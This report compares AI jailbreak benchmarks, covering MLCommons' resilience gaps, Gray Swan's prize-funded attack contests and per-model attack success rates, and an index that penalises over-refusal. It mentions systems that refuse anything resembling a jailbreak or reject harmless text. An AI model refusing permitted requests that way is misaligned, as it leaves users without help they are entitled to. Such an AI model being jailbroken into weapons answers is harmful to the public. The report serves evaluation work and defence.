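MLCommons' first jailbreak benchmark, version 0.5, tested 39 text models. Their average safety score fell by 19.81 percentage points under attack, according to MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, but the results page, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, did not identify which model received which score. This kept attackers from using the scores to pick a target, but it also kept buyers from comparing models and put no pressure on any particular developer.

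Version 1.0, from October 2026, names the eight systems it grades. Maple and colleagues gave the systems' developers 14 days' notice. They publish an overall grade and a resilience gap for each system, but combine the results for all eight when reporting on a particular hazard or class of attack. The combined results show that attacks raised the rate of unsafe answers most for violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons, but not which system was weakest on either.

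They withheld this for two reasons. For weapons, they feared that the worst outcome would be catastrophic, and they don't expect ever to publish results for individual systems. For the other hazards, the results aren't accurate enough, because their automated grader makes too many mistakes and they tested only 24 requests per hazard. They plan to publish more once they can give reliable margins of error.

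Withholding results also has drawbacks, as in the case of child sexual exploitation. Maple and colleagues gave this category the same scrutiny as weapons because such material has no lawful purpose. But child-safety experts told them that results for individual systems would help organizations that respond to this abuse, so the team expects to publish those results in future versions.

MLCommons keeps the attacks secret, but authorized auditors and trusted researchers can examine them under controlled conditions. One member organization has reviewed how MLCommons carried out the attacks. The 264 underlying requests are less secret because they come from a public practice set of about 12,000. A developer could train a model to refuse everything in that set without knowing how MLCommons would disguise the requests. MLCommons plans to draw the requests from a private set in the future.

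The resilience gap can also mislead anyone who treats it as a ranking of safety. If system A gives acceptable answers to 98% of plain requests and 88% of attacked ones, and system B to 80% and 78%, then B has the smaller gap, at two points against ten. But under attack, B gives unsafe answers 22% of the time, compared with 12% for A. Maple and colleagues treat safety without attacks and resistance to attacks as separate properties, and readers need measures of both.

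Three of the five larger systems had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. The gap averaged about 21 points for the three smaller systems and 7.57 for all eight, so the five larger ones must have averaged about zero. They may be robust, or they may have failed to understand the disguised requests. Maple and colleagues also suggest that some systems refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, the same behavior that made some defended models reject harmless text.

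MLCommons takes its attacks from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, and doesn't invent new ones. All the systems in a version face the same attacks, so their scores are fairly comparable, though a small Qwen model may look weaker because it was used to help generate one attack and choose the settings for others. Scores from different versions are not comparable. The fall from 19.81 points to 7.57 doesn't show that models became safer, because MLCommons changed the models, the attacks and the grading between versions.

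Version 1.0 covers only open-weight models, which anyone can download. MLCommons chose them partly to keep its prompts off developers' servers. But someone who downloads a model can tamper with it directly, so resistance to clever prompts is weaker protection for these models than for an online service.

### Gray Swan pays people for new attacks

Gray Swan runs an online Arena in which people compete for money by getting AI models to break their rules. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes the version that opened on October 20, 2026. The new version's first big contest offered $300,000 for prompt injections against AI agents, and Gray Swan released new scenarios every week until November 2. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Reflection AI paid for the prizes.

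These attacks are adaptive, but they take a lot of effort. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that contestants in 2024 could often break the weakest models within minutes and usually broke the strongest within about a day. Models have since become much more robust, and attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, so fewer people are able and willing to do it. Fredrikson's company sells this kind of testing, so he benefits if it seems difficult.

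Contest results, like those of other adaptive tests, are hard to compare. Gray Swan reduces one source of bias by hiding the models' identities during a contest, so contestants can't go easier on a company they like or give up early on one with a strong reputation. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that in a November 2026 contest, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A contest with different scenarios could produce very different rates for the same models.

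*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan launched the tracker on December 1. The tracker offers a partial solution because it combines new attacks from human contestants with a common test for different models. Gray Swan's researchers use the contestants' attacks in private benchmarks that they run on each new model. The attacks are somewhat less effective there because they were adapted to earlier models.

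On its chemical weapons benchmark, Gray Swan puts the chance that a single attempt succeeds at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the figures are 2.9% and 6.2%. OpenAI also did better than Google in FAR.AI's test, but that test counts only jailbreaks that work on most requests in an area, so a model that occasionally answers harmful requests could still have a perfect record. At Astra's 1.4% rate for chemical weapons, at least one of 50 independent attempts would succeed about half the time.

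The Arena can't keep its attacks completely secret, because the people who invent them know what worked. Participants in Gray Swan's private contests sign nondisclosure agreements, which suit tests of models without their usual safeguards. Developers whose models Gray Swan ranks also sponsor its prizes and use its testing services. Anderson worried about this kind of relationship in security evaluations, though it doesn't show that the results are biased.

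### A score for harmless requests

A model can do well in all three designs by refusing too much. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on December 1 that tries to correct this. The index combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses, which gets more weight, with the share of similar harmless requests it answers, so a model that refuses everything can't come first.

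Four of the index's five tests use public evaluations, which developers can prepare for. The fifth tests whether refusals hold up against common jailbreak techniques. Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models without any added safety filters. This is realistic for an attacker, who can remove the filters from a downloaded model, but less realistic for a company that plans to add its own filters.

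### How the three designs compare

| | FAR.AI | MLCommons | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the attacks | FAR.AI; developers, governments and approved researchers can get the full report | MLCommons, authorized auditors and trusted researchers | Contestants see their own; Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private |
| How often they change | When FAR.AI revises its standard, though it could draw new combinations at any time | With new versions | Constantly during contests |
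| What they cost | About $3,650 and $5,000 in fees for the two weaker models, plus staff | No prizes; mostly adapts published attacks | $300,000 in prizes for one contest; over $1 million since 2024 |
| How comparable scores are | Good within an edition | Good within a version, poor between versions | Limited between contests, better on the private benchmarks |
| Public results for each model | By area of harm | Overall only | By area of harm |

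FAR.AI's method is the cheapest way to find models with obvious weaknesses, and Gray Swan's is the most likely to find something new. An organizer could test models with random combinations first, then pay people to attack the ones that pass. Most of the money would then go to testing the highest-ranked models, where fixed attacks reveal least.

The rankings differ most in what they publish about the worst harms. FAR.AI has a better justification for publishing details than MLCommons would, because the companies it ranks can fix their models for all users, which developers of open-weight models can't do.

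But few buyers need to know which model is weakest on chemical weapons. A company choosing a customer-service assistant can manage with an overall grade, and FAR.AI already gives developers and governments the full report. FAR.AI could keep most of the public pressure by publishing only the overall ranking and sharing the results for each area privately. Some outside groups would then have to ask for information they need, as the child-safety experts' advice to MLCommons shows, but attackers would no longer get a list of which models are weakest in each area.
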